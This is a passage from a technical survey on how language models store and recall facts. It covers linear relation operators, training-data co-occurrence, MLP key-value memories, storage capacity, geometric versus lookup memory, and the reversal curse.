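If the weights $c_k(r)$ captured what relations mean, the network could build operators for new relations. Christ and colleagues trained it on about three quarters of the 79 relations and had it produce operators for the other 20. It beat the most-common-object strategy on 15 of them and the Jacobian method on 12. But it succeeded only on relations so close to a training relation that the two operators were practically interchangeable, so it was reusing an existing operator rather than composing a new one.

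The outcome was very different for arithmetic. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", again holding out a quarter of them. The network's operators for the held-out relations gave the right number in 96% of cases. Operators that only extracted a shared property couldn't do this, because all the objects are numbers and 13 has to lead to 19 under "number plus 6" but to 10 under "number minus 3". Linear operators on GPT-J's vectors can therefore be specific to a relation, and operators for new relations can be predicted from a regular pattern among the existing ones.

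The task depends heavily on that pattern. "Plus 7" lies between "plus 6" and "plus 8", but "mother of" has no such position between two other relations. When Christ and colleagues gave the relations random vectors, the network still memorised its training examples but did far worse on held-out ones. The network was also trained on correct sums, so its success isn't evidence that GPT-J adds numbers in this way.

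### How often subject and object appear together

Training data may also explain why some relations have good operators. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compares each relation's causality score with the average number of times its subjects and objects occur in the same stretch of training text. It covers 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For OLMo, the researchers searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and also tested saved versions from eight points in training.

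The correlation with causality was 0.82 for this count, 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the frequency of the object alone. Causality was nearly always over 0.9 when the average count exceeded a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold usually had good operators no matter when in training they reached it, even as early as 41 billion tokens into training.

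Accuracy follows a similar pattern, but it can be much lower or higher than causality. At one stage, the operator for the countries of foods had a causality score of 65%, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. For stars, OLMo-7B named 84% of constellations correctly after five examples, but causality was only 44%, and these subjects and objects occurred together only about 21 times on average.

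The researchers also reversed the prediction. They trained a regression model to estimate how often a name appears in the training data from how well the operator works for it. They trained it on one language model and tested it on another, counting an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten:

| Prediction | From operator scores | From the model's probabilities | Always the average count |
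|---|---|---|---|
| Object, OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object, GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject–object pair, OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pair, GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Predictions for single objects are clearly useful in one direction, but predictions for pairs are close to the baseline in the other. Individual errors can be very large. The regression estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" from Prince William's entry and 131 from Prince Harry's, but the real count was 27,094.

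The frequency results don't settle claim 3. A general operator for "capital of" should work for any country, however rare, so it would count against the claim if the model learned a pair only when that pair appeared often. But the thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they fit both a model that learns this way and one that learns an operator from a relation's common pairs and then applies it to rare ones. Distinguishing the two would require training models on text in which a researcher controls how often each pair appears. The study didn't do this because of the cost, and it makes no causal claim.

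Evidence about individual countries points towards the pairs. Rohweder and colleagues tested operators in OLMo-3-7B on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The model itself answered correctly for all 22. The operator for capitals was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, the operator returned Paris.

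### Predicting success without the relation

To measure how prominent an answer is in the subject's vector before any question, Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. That lens averages the model's derivatives over a thousand varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

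Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, and the average also runs over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the unembedding gives the lens's ranking of words. The relation operator uses the same kind of derivative, but only for prompts about one relation, and adds an offset.

The entity lens lies between the two. It uses only subjects of one type, such as countries, and always the prompt "{} is known for". For a subject with vector $\mathbf{s}$ and reference subjects with vectors $\mathbf{s}_i$ and Jacobians $J_i$, it has two versions:

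$$\text{NEL}(\mathbf{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,\mathbf{s}, \qquad \text{CEL}(\mathbf{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i).$$

The contrastive version, CEL, removes what the subject shares with the references. For Russia, this favours "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". CEL can also remove the answer when the references share it. When Rohweder and colleagues applied CEL to French speakers, the median rank of the word "French" was 47 with eight non-French references and 665 with eight French ones. Its rank under the plain version, NEL, barely changed.

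For each relation, they noted how highly the lens ranked the model's own answer and took the median over subjects:

$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}\,\log_{10}(\text{rank of the model's answer}).$$

This is the score that had a correlation of 0.74 with the operators' faithfulness, even though the lens for countries is the same whether the question is about capitals or currencies. These examples from OLMo-3-7B give the object cardinality (the mean number of subjects per object) and convert $A_r$ back into a rank:

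| Relation | Object cardinality | Operator's faithfulness | Answer's median rank in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 95% | 17 |
| Person to native language | 30.6 | 92% | 49 |
| Landmark to continent | 189.4 | 92% | 270 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 5,100 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

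Relations with only a few common answers could be easier for both the lens and the operator, because those answers are easy to guess. Adjusting for the number of distinct answers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.76. Adjusting for how common the answer tokens are had about the same effect, and adjusting for both raised it to 0.78. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80. The lens also predicted faithfulness better than counts from the training data did. In the same model, the frequency of subject and object together had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, and the frequency of the object alone had 0.57.

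To check that the lens measures prominence, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject. The model mentioned the right country for 96% of cities, but a person's father in only 11% of cases. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the right object in its top five.

The result varies between models, though. In GPT-J, the correlation for CEL was 0.43, and the ordinary logit lens did slightly better. In Qwen3 8B, the logit lens reached 0.79 and CEL 0.66, but CEL dropped to 0.34 when the prompt had no line break before the subject's name. These figures support the general idea that linearity depends on what the subject's vector makes prominent, but they don't support CEL as the best way to measure that prominence.

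### Object cardinality and faults in the data

The lens predicts least well for relations with very few or very many possible objects. Faithfulness was 24 percentage points higher than predicted for the continents of landmarks and 29 points higher for the gender of names. An operator can do well on these relations by choosing among a few answers, even if none of them is prominent for the particular subject. The study of training data left out the landmark relation because 74% of the landmarks in the dataset are in Antarctica.

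For fathers, mothers and chief executives, faithfulness was 26 to 38 points lower than predicted. In these relations, almost every subject has a different object, so an operator's output has to match one name out of hundreds, and small errors can change the answer. Popovič and Färber suggest another reason some relations are hard to read out linearly. If several relations connect the same two entities, as when a founder also runs the company, the model may encode them in overlapping directions. Their data can't separate this from other explanations, such as some relations being harder for the model to recognise in text.

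Faults in the data also affect which relations appear linear. One fault is that only the first token of an answer is scored. In the mother and father relations, more than half of the distinct objects share their first token with another object, so a matching first token may not identify the right person. The two relations about presidents' years initially had a faithfulness of 100%, because the tokenizer puts a separate space before a number and both the operator and the model were predicting that space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Without the correction, the lens's correlation with faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

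*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) avoids first-token scoring. It trains a linear map from the subject's vector to the object's vector, generates a full name from the result, and counts only exact matches.

The model also sometimes links a name to a different subject from the one in the dataset. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control, a way of running machine tools. This may help explain the odd results for constellations. "Cnc" is the abbreviation for Cancer, so a model given a list of stars can derive the constellation from the name, even if it stores no separate fact about that star.

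### Which part of the operator carries the relation

Rohweder and colleagues also took operators apart. An operator is the sum of a subject term, $\beta W_r\mathbf{s}$, and an offset, $\mathbf{b}_r$, so the subject term of one relation can be combined with the offset of another. They did this for a country's capital and its largest city, using the 22 countries where these differ, and for the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table gives the number of right answers for the relation that the offset comes from:

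| Offset from | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | NEL as subject term | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the offset for capitals, the matrix for largest cities worked as well as the matrix for capitals. The offset therefore seems to determine which of the two relations the operator computes. Matrices aren't completely interchangeable, since one estimated from a prompt about currencies gave only six capitals. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may both extract something like "cities of this country", with the offset shifting the result towards capitals or large cities. That would fit the coarse properties described by Christ and colleagues and would also explain why operators compress so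 well. The samples are small, however, and Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta$ after looking at an earlier analysis of some of the same subjects.

If the matrix is shared, the relation only adds a fixed amount to each object's score, as in the voting scheme that Chughtai and colleagues found. Such an operator can separate Canberra from Sydney because only Canberra is a capital, but it can't represent two relations whose objects swap between subjects, like the birthplaces and places of death of Ann and Ben in the earlier example.

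### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A relation could still be a separable part of the model's computation even if the linear operators describe it poorly. Several studies have tested this by moving hidden states between prompts. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) transplanted states from one prompt into a second prompt with a different subject and relation. For countries and languages, transplanting layers 9 to 17 produced the answer for the first prompt's relation and the second prompt's subject in 85.5% of cases, and the first prompt's own answer in 4.1%. Transplanting layers 18 to 32 produced the combined answer in 2.6% of cases and the first prompt's own answer in 97.5%.

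In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) found the same order in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. For example, Agarwal took the last position's hidden state from a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. The model should then output "French" if the state carries only the relation, or "Japanese" if it carries the finished answer. At the best layer in each model, the relation alone transferred in 79% to 86% of cases, and the finished answer in at most 11%. The subject began to control the output 10 to 16 layers later than the relation did.

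These transfers are better evidence for claim 3 than swapping vectors at the relation's own words, because the state at the last position is no longer close to any one word. The relation is evidently present there as a signal that works with different subjects. The relation's wording may still matter, since Valer and colleagues found that rephrasing a question could change how well a linear probe recovered the answer.

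The evidence that entities are separable is more mixed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes replacing the direction for one entity, such as France, with the direction for another, such as China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents. If the model looked facts up in a graph, the answer would change to China's every time. Across 16 relations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. The replacement worked best for countries and badly for number words.

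None of these experiments rules out voting. Capitals and languages are different kinds of answer, so a signal that raises the scores of all languages would also turn "Paris" into "French". Rohweder and colleagues suggest that fathers and mothers would be the strongest test in the dataset, because the two relations share 748 subjects and both have people as objects. The current operators are not good enough for that test, and even with better ones, a signal that favoured men's or women's names could distinguish the two relations.

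Birthplace and place of death would be a harder test, because the same city can be the object of either. A researcher could look for pairs of people like Ann, who was born in Rome and died in Paris, and Ben, who was born in Paris and died in Rome. The model would have to answer correctly where each person was born and where each died, and the scoring would have to use complete names. Operators that only extract "associated city" would give the same city for a person's birth and death. Operators with a shared matrix and separate offsets could get at most three of the four answers right, so getting all four would require the matrices to differ too.

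If the linear operators failed, the computation might still be separable but nonlinear, which researchers could test by moving hidden states between prompts. For example, if Ann was born in Rome and died in Paris, and Ben died in Rome, researchers could take the hidden state at the last position of "Ben died in" and put it into "Ann was born in". The model would output "Rome" if this copied Ben's answer or left Ann's unchanged. It would output "Paris" only if the transplanted state carried the relation "died in" and the later layers applied it to Ann.

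## How facts are held in weights and embeddings: lookup and geometry

Linear operators describe how a model reads out a fact, but they don't show where the fact was stored. In the lookup account, the vector for Miles Davis is an arbitrary label, and weights elsewhere link that label to "trumpet". In the geometric account, the vector itself encodes the fact that he played the trumpet, and later layers only have to extract it. The difference matters for claim 3 because a lookup can have a separate entry for every pair of subject and relation, with no component for the relation itself, whereas extracting facts from a vector could work the same way for every subject.

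### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has the form of a memory. Its first matrix has a row $\mathbf{k}_i$ for each neuron, called a key, and its second matrix has a row $\mathbf{v}_i$, called a value. Leaving out the offset, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i,$$

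where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Every key that matches the input adds its value to the output. In the simplest kind of lookup, one key would respond to "Miles Davis plays the" and its value would raise the score of "trumpet".

The keys they examined were less specific than that. They took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. The patterns were mostly shared wording in the lower layers, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and mostly shared topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. One key in layer 10 responded to statements that something is part of a group, whether the subject was an athlete, a delegate or *Toy Story*, so it looks more like part of a relation than an entry for a single fact.

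The values were also hard to read individually. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed its key's strongest passage in at most 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any single value. So if a layer stores a fact, it probably spreads the fact over many entries.

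### How one matrix can hold many facts

Facts can share weights without getting lost. Suppose every entity has a random vector of length 1, and a matrix has to take each subject's vector $\mathbf{e}_x$ to its object's vector $\mathbf{u}_{f(x)}$. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use

$$W = \sum_x \mathbf{u}_{f(x)}\,\mathbf{e}_x^\top.$$

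Each term is an outer product, a matrix that returns the object's vector when it receives the subject's vector and returns very little when it receives an unrelated one. Adding one more term adds one more association, which is the idea behind rank-one edits of facts. Applying the whole sum to one subject gives

$$W\mathbf{e}_x = \mathbf{u}_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (\mathbf{e}_{x'}\cdot\mathbf{e}_x)\,\mathbf{u}_{f(x')}.$$

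The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. Random vectors with $d$ coordinates have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each interfering term raises or lowers a wrong object's score by about $1/d$. For $N$ associations these changes typically add up to $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the right object scores about 1. The matrix can therefore store about as many associations as it has entries, $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Perpendicular vectors would remove the interference but limit the matrix to $d$ associations, because only $d$ of them fit into $d$ dimensions.

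This calculation assumes that each object belongs to one subject. If $n$ musicians share "trumpet", the interference in its score grows to about $\sqrt{n/d}$, and the capacity can fall to around $d$. An MLP can reduce this interference because its nonlinear step can, in effect, raise every dot product to a power, which leaves 1 unchanged and makes small numbers much smaller.

Nichani and colleagues store triples in a network where attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector and the MLP maps each sum to an object. The number of MLP weights has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. This design is the most literal way for a network to store a list of triples, but no part of the MLP represents "plays the instrument". Each pair of subject and relation is a separate input, so the MLP can't apply the relation to a musician whose instrument it hasn't stored.

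They also give a construction without an MLP, in which the attention weights map a subject to the sum of all its objects and a relation to the sum of all the objects it can have. The right object appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This is the voting that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, and it has the same limit. The proof requires that no two relations share an object, which excludes the case of Ann and Ben, one of whom was born in Rome and died in Paris, and the other the reverse.

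When Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified attention model on such facts, it learned about relations before subjects. For a while, if asked for the capital of France, it would have given the capital of a random country.

### How many facts fit

A random choice among 4,096 objects takes $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits to record. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations there are 65,536 facts, which take 786,432 bits. If every subject has a different object within each relation, about 692,000 bits are enough, because each choice leaves fewer objects for the remaining subjects. No form of storage can use fewer bits for random facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives the general rule that, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, a model that can store any set of $K$ facts with $V$ possible objects needs on the order of $K\log V$ parameters. *MLPs are Hebbians*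 (2026) constructs MLPs that reach this rate inside a transformer.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge trained models store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and trained GPT-2-style models on their biographies. One person's details amount to about 47.6 bits. They calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

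Later estimates vary with the task. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for random labels. The last column applies each estimate to the 65,536 facts at 12 bits each:

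| Study | Material | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 218,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 393,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances | 1 | 786,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 983,000 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, but it is less than one bit for each of Wikidata's 16 billion triples. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

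These studies agree that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) disputes this, reporting that the number of stored facts grows exponentially with the length of the model's vectors. It attributes the earlier results to too little training and too narrow a search for good training settings. At fixed precision and depth, the weights inside the layers can't hold exponentially many facts, because the number of weights grows only with the square of the vector length. The table of input vectors has room for them because it gains a row for every new entity.

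Two other results from Allen-Zhu and Li give evidence about the form of storage, which a count of bits doesn't. Rewording each biography many times didn't reduce the number of facts a model could hold, so the models evidently didn't store a fact again for every phrasing, as the sentence table described earlier would. Varied wording also matters for using the facts. In earlier work by the same researchers, models trained on only one wording could memorise it, but they could hardly ever answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning.

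The other result is that facts can be stored outside the MLP layers. Models without any MLP layers still reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, although with 100 appearances, removing these layers reduced capacity by more than a third.

### Facts inside the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows how subjects' own vectors could hold the facts. Each object has a code made of 1s and −1s, and a subject's vector lists the codes of its objects, with one block per relation. Let Rome be (1, 1) and Paris (1, −1), with birthplace in the first block and place of death in the second:

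$$\text{Ann} = (1, 1 \mid 1, -1), \qquad \text{Ben} = (1, -1 \mid 1, 1).$$

The relation's vector contains only its number $j$, and attention brings the two vectors together. The MLP then has to return block $j$. For each block $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ it subtracts a penalty of $2|\ell - j|$ from every coordinate:

$$\sum_\ell \Big[\text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{b}_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-\mathbf{b}_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big)\Big].$$

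The requested block has a penalty of 0 and is unchanged. Every other block has a penalty of at least 2, which is larger than any entry, so both ReLU terms are zero. For "Ann died in", $j$ is 2, so the first block becomes zero and the second gives (1, −1), which is Paris. The same MLP gives Rome for Ben, so this arrangement handles the case that voting can't.

The MLP uses the relation to select part of the subject's vector. It contains no facts about Ann or Ben, and it would work for any other person whose vector had the same layout. Each relation also corresponds to a linear operator, a matrix that copies only one block of the subject's vector. Two relations have different matrices even if they have the same possible objects. This is an example of what claim 3 requires.

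To distinguish $N$ objects, a code needs at least $\log_2 N$ entries. The proof uses $6\log_2 N$ so that the codes are different enough for a dot product to identify the right one. With $R$ relations, a subject's vector has $6R\log_2 N + 1$ entries, or 1,153 for the 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Doubling the number of subjects would add 96 entries to each vector. Most of the storage moves from the layers to the table of input vectors, but the total doesn't shrink, because every subject has its own row.

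### Whether training finds this arrangement

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each relation paired these subjects with the same 4,096 possible objects in a different random order. In some runs, the model learned its input vectors. In others, the researchers froze them at random values, as in the theory of Nichani and colleagues. To memorise all 16 relations, the model needed input vectors with 128 dimensions when it could learn them and 512 when they were frozen.

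Capacity may explain this. With vectors of length 128, the MLP had about 131,000 weights. Even at 3.6 bits each, they could hold only about 472,000 of the 692,000 bits that the facts require. At length 512, the MLP had about 2.1 million weights, so it had plenty of room for a lookup.

As the number of subjects rose from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, the length of the learned vectors had to grow only with the logarithm of that number. The length of frozen vectors had to grow in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP's width was fixed, and with the square root of that number when the MLP widened along with the vectors. Both results for frozen vectors fit a lookup whose capacity depends on the number of MLP weights.

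Several tests indicate that the learned vectors contain the facts. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from subjects to objects and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps were nearly perfect for learned vectors long enough to store the facts, and at chance for frozen ones. The researchers also used the maps to replace one object in a subject's vector, much as Hernandez and colleagues edited GPT-J. The model then usually gave the new object for that relation and kept its answers for the other relations.

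In the most telling test, the researchers kept the trained MLP and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that contained the new objects. Without further training, the model got a substantial share of the new facts right. An MLP that had memorised the old pairs would have scored at chance, and the models trained with frozen vectors scored close to that.

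When models with vectors that are too short make a mistake, they usually give the object of another fact about the same subject, such as Ann's birthplace instead of her place of death. Wrong answers chosen at random would do this only 0.37% of the time.

| Input vectors | Length | Accuracy | Errors that name another of the subject's objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
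| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

At equal accuracy, these errors are much more common with learned vectors. But 39% is still far above chance, so such errors alone don't show that a memory is geometric. The researchers compare the pattern to a language model confusing one capital city with another, but that seems to be a different mistake, in which the relation is right and the subject is wrong. In their experiments, only about 3% of errors in most of the models with learned vectors gave the object of the right relation for a similar subject. Confusing capitals is closer to the early stage of training that Nichani and colleagues describe.

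### Questions with several steps

The selector returns a code for the object but not the object's own list of facts. Answering "Who is the mother of Ben's wife?" also requires the facts about Ben's wife. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves what resources a model needs to answer such questions without writing down the intermediate person.

One solution is to go back to a lookup at every step, which needs an MLP whose width is proportional to the number of facts. The other is to store the answer to every possible chain in the subject's vector. With 16 relations, the vector needs 16 blocks for one-step questions but $16^4 = 65{,}536$ for four-step questions. A lower bound shows that these sizes are close to unavoidable at the two extremes, but it leaves a gap for vectors of intermediate length.

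If the model writes out each intermediate answer (chain of thought), one layer is enough for any number of steps. For $k$ steps, a vector length on the order of $R\log N + k$ is enough. When the model writes the wife's name, her vector becomes the next input, and the selector can then work on it. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that learned their vectors and wrote out the steps were nearly perfect with up to four steps and 16 relations. Their training text included the correct intermediate answers. Without written steps, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

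### The evidence from pretrained models

The linear probes of pretrained models mentioned earlier come from the same study. They covered five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, and 42 relations involving people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Their target was the unembedding row for the object's first token. This is a stricter target than the one Hernandez and colleagues used, since their operators only had to approximate the model's last hidden state.

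At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 58% to 66% of the facts about people, depending on the model, and for 33% to 46% of those about films. Claude had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, an existing dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata triples. The probes were right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for the languages people speak but 30% to 40% for their birthplaces.

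These results support claim 2, but a probe can't show that later layers select facts from the subject's vector. The experiments that changed or replaced facts used one-layer transformers, random facts and one token per entity.

### Geometry without relations

The facts in those experiments had labelled relations. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) study graphs whose edges have no labels. They contrast two ways to compute the score of entity $v$ after entity $u$:

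$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

In an associative memory, the vectors $\Phi$ are arbitrary and the matrix $W$ stores the edges. In a geometric memory, two entities score highly when their vectors point in similar directions, without a stored list of edges. Entities several edges apart can therefore have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training.

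A task on a path-star graph, which has a central node and many arms of equal length, shows the difference. The training text included every edge in both directions, since models often can't reverse an edge they saw in only one direction. It also included the complete path from the centre to the tip for some arms. The researchers then named the tip of another arm and asked the model for the path to it.

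The first step is the hardest, because the centre has many neighbours and only one leads to that tip. Transformers trained on the edges and on this step alone still chose the right neighbour, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. A lookup would have to trace the arm back through as many as ten edges before the model writes anything, and without feedback on the steps in between, the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the arm. In the models' learned vectors, however, the tip of an arm lies close to the first node of the same arm, so one comparison is enough to choose the right neighbour.

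It is unclear why training produces this geometry, since a lookup would fit the edges equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues test four explanations and reject each one:

- Practice in finding paths could encourage the geometry, but it also appears when the training text contains only edges.
- A lookup might not fit into the model, but the same small models memorise the edges that way when their vectors are frozen.
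- A lookup might be harder to find, but on small graphs training finds one in about two steps, while the geometry takes about 100.
- The geometry might be more compact, but for sparse graphs such as the path-star, a lookup needs at most twice as many bits.

Part of the answer comes from a simpler network. It has only an input and an output layer, which share the same vectors, so it can't use an ordinary lookup. Its vectors come to follow the graph's main eigenvectors, which are patterns across all the nodes that reflect the graph's large-scale layout. These patterns also dominate counts of long walks through the graph, which is why they carry information about distant nodes. They emerge even when the vectors are long enough to hold much more detail. This doesn't explain why a deeper network that has already learned a lookup then develops a geometry.

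The missing relation labels matter most for the graph hypothesis. A model that stored the five-fact graph this way would place Miles Davis, Alton and Illinois near one another, which would connect Davis with Illinois even if no training text mentioned them together. But nearness doesn't distinguish being born in Illinois from dying there. The geometric score, like DistMult's, is also the same in both directions. Vectors can therefore encode the shape of a graph without any relation operators, so finding such a shape in a language model would not be evidence for claim 3.

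### Where the parts of a triple sit

| Account | Subject's vector | Relation | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP lookup (Nichani and colleagues) | Arbitrary label | Arbitrary label added to the subject's | Association in the MLP weights for each subject and relation |
| Attention lookup (Nichani and colleagues) | Arbitrary label | Raises the scores of all its possible objects | Attention weights that link the subject to all its objects |
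| Vector with selector (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*) | Codes of all the subject's objects | Selects one code | Part of the subject's vector |
| Unlabelled geometry (Noroozizadeh and colleagues) | Position in the graph | None | Nearness of two vectors |

A large model could combine lookup and geometry at different depths. In the model imagined earlier, for example, early layers look up each musician and add an instrument to the name's vector. A name like "Miles Davis" would need this lookup because it spans several tokens, so no single row of the input table can hold the facts about him. For the 4,096 subjects, the early layers would then need one entry per subject instead of one per fact, but each entry would have to hold $16 \times 12 = 192$ bits.

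This would explain why probes and linear operators work better after the early layers have added information to the subject's vector. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the probes' mean reciprocal rank for facts about people averages 0.44 on the input vectors and 0.69 at the best layer.

Other facts may stay in lookup form. For example, linear operators recover almost none of the chief executives that GPT-J can name. This could happen if a later layer looked up the company and the relation together, but a nonlinear selector could produce the same result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix lookup and geometry, because transformers' vectors are less orderly than those of the simpler network. They don't yet have a way to separate the two forms in a deep model.

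Repeating the fact-replacement test in a pretrained model would help show whether later layers select facts by relation. A researcher could replace a subject's middle-layer vector with one calculated to contain several new facts, then ask about each of them. If the later layers do select by relation, the model should answer each question with the corresponding new object. Hernandez and colleagues changed one fact at a time and scored only the relation they had edited.

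Some designers now build lookup tables into language models. Reading one row of a table takes very little computation, however many rows there are, while an ordinary MLP layer uses all its weights for every token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives this efficiency as a reason for new architectures with embedding tables at each layer, and cites *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026). Such tables could make stored facts easier to locate, but the rest of the network would still have to identify which fact answers a question.

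## Running a relation backwards and chaining two relations

A program can easily invert or chain relations in a graph without adding any triples, because it can follow an edge in either direction and then follow another edge from the node it reaches. If a language model stored facts as a graph and could traverse it, learning the individual facts would be enough for both operations. A model that can state the facts but can't invert or chain them is therefore evidence against claim 4, that graph operations work inside models.

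### Facts learned in one direction

Inverting a relation can require changing the relation as well as swapping the names. For example, the inverse of "husband" is "wife". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Some relations, such as "plays the instrument", have thousands of right answers in reverse. Tests of inversion therefore mostly use descriptions that fit only one person.

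Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up celebrities and descriptions, so that GPT-3 couldn't already know the answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means training it further, on 30 facts with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and 30 with the description first. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences are reversible. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

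| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model also assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset, so it showed no sign of partial knowledge. The result was the same with other models, other training settings and a much larger dataset.

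Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text, and GPT-4 may have learned not to answer questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training had the same gap.

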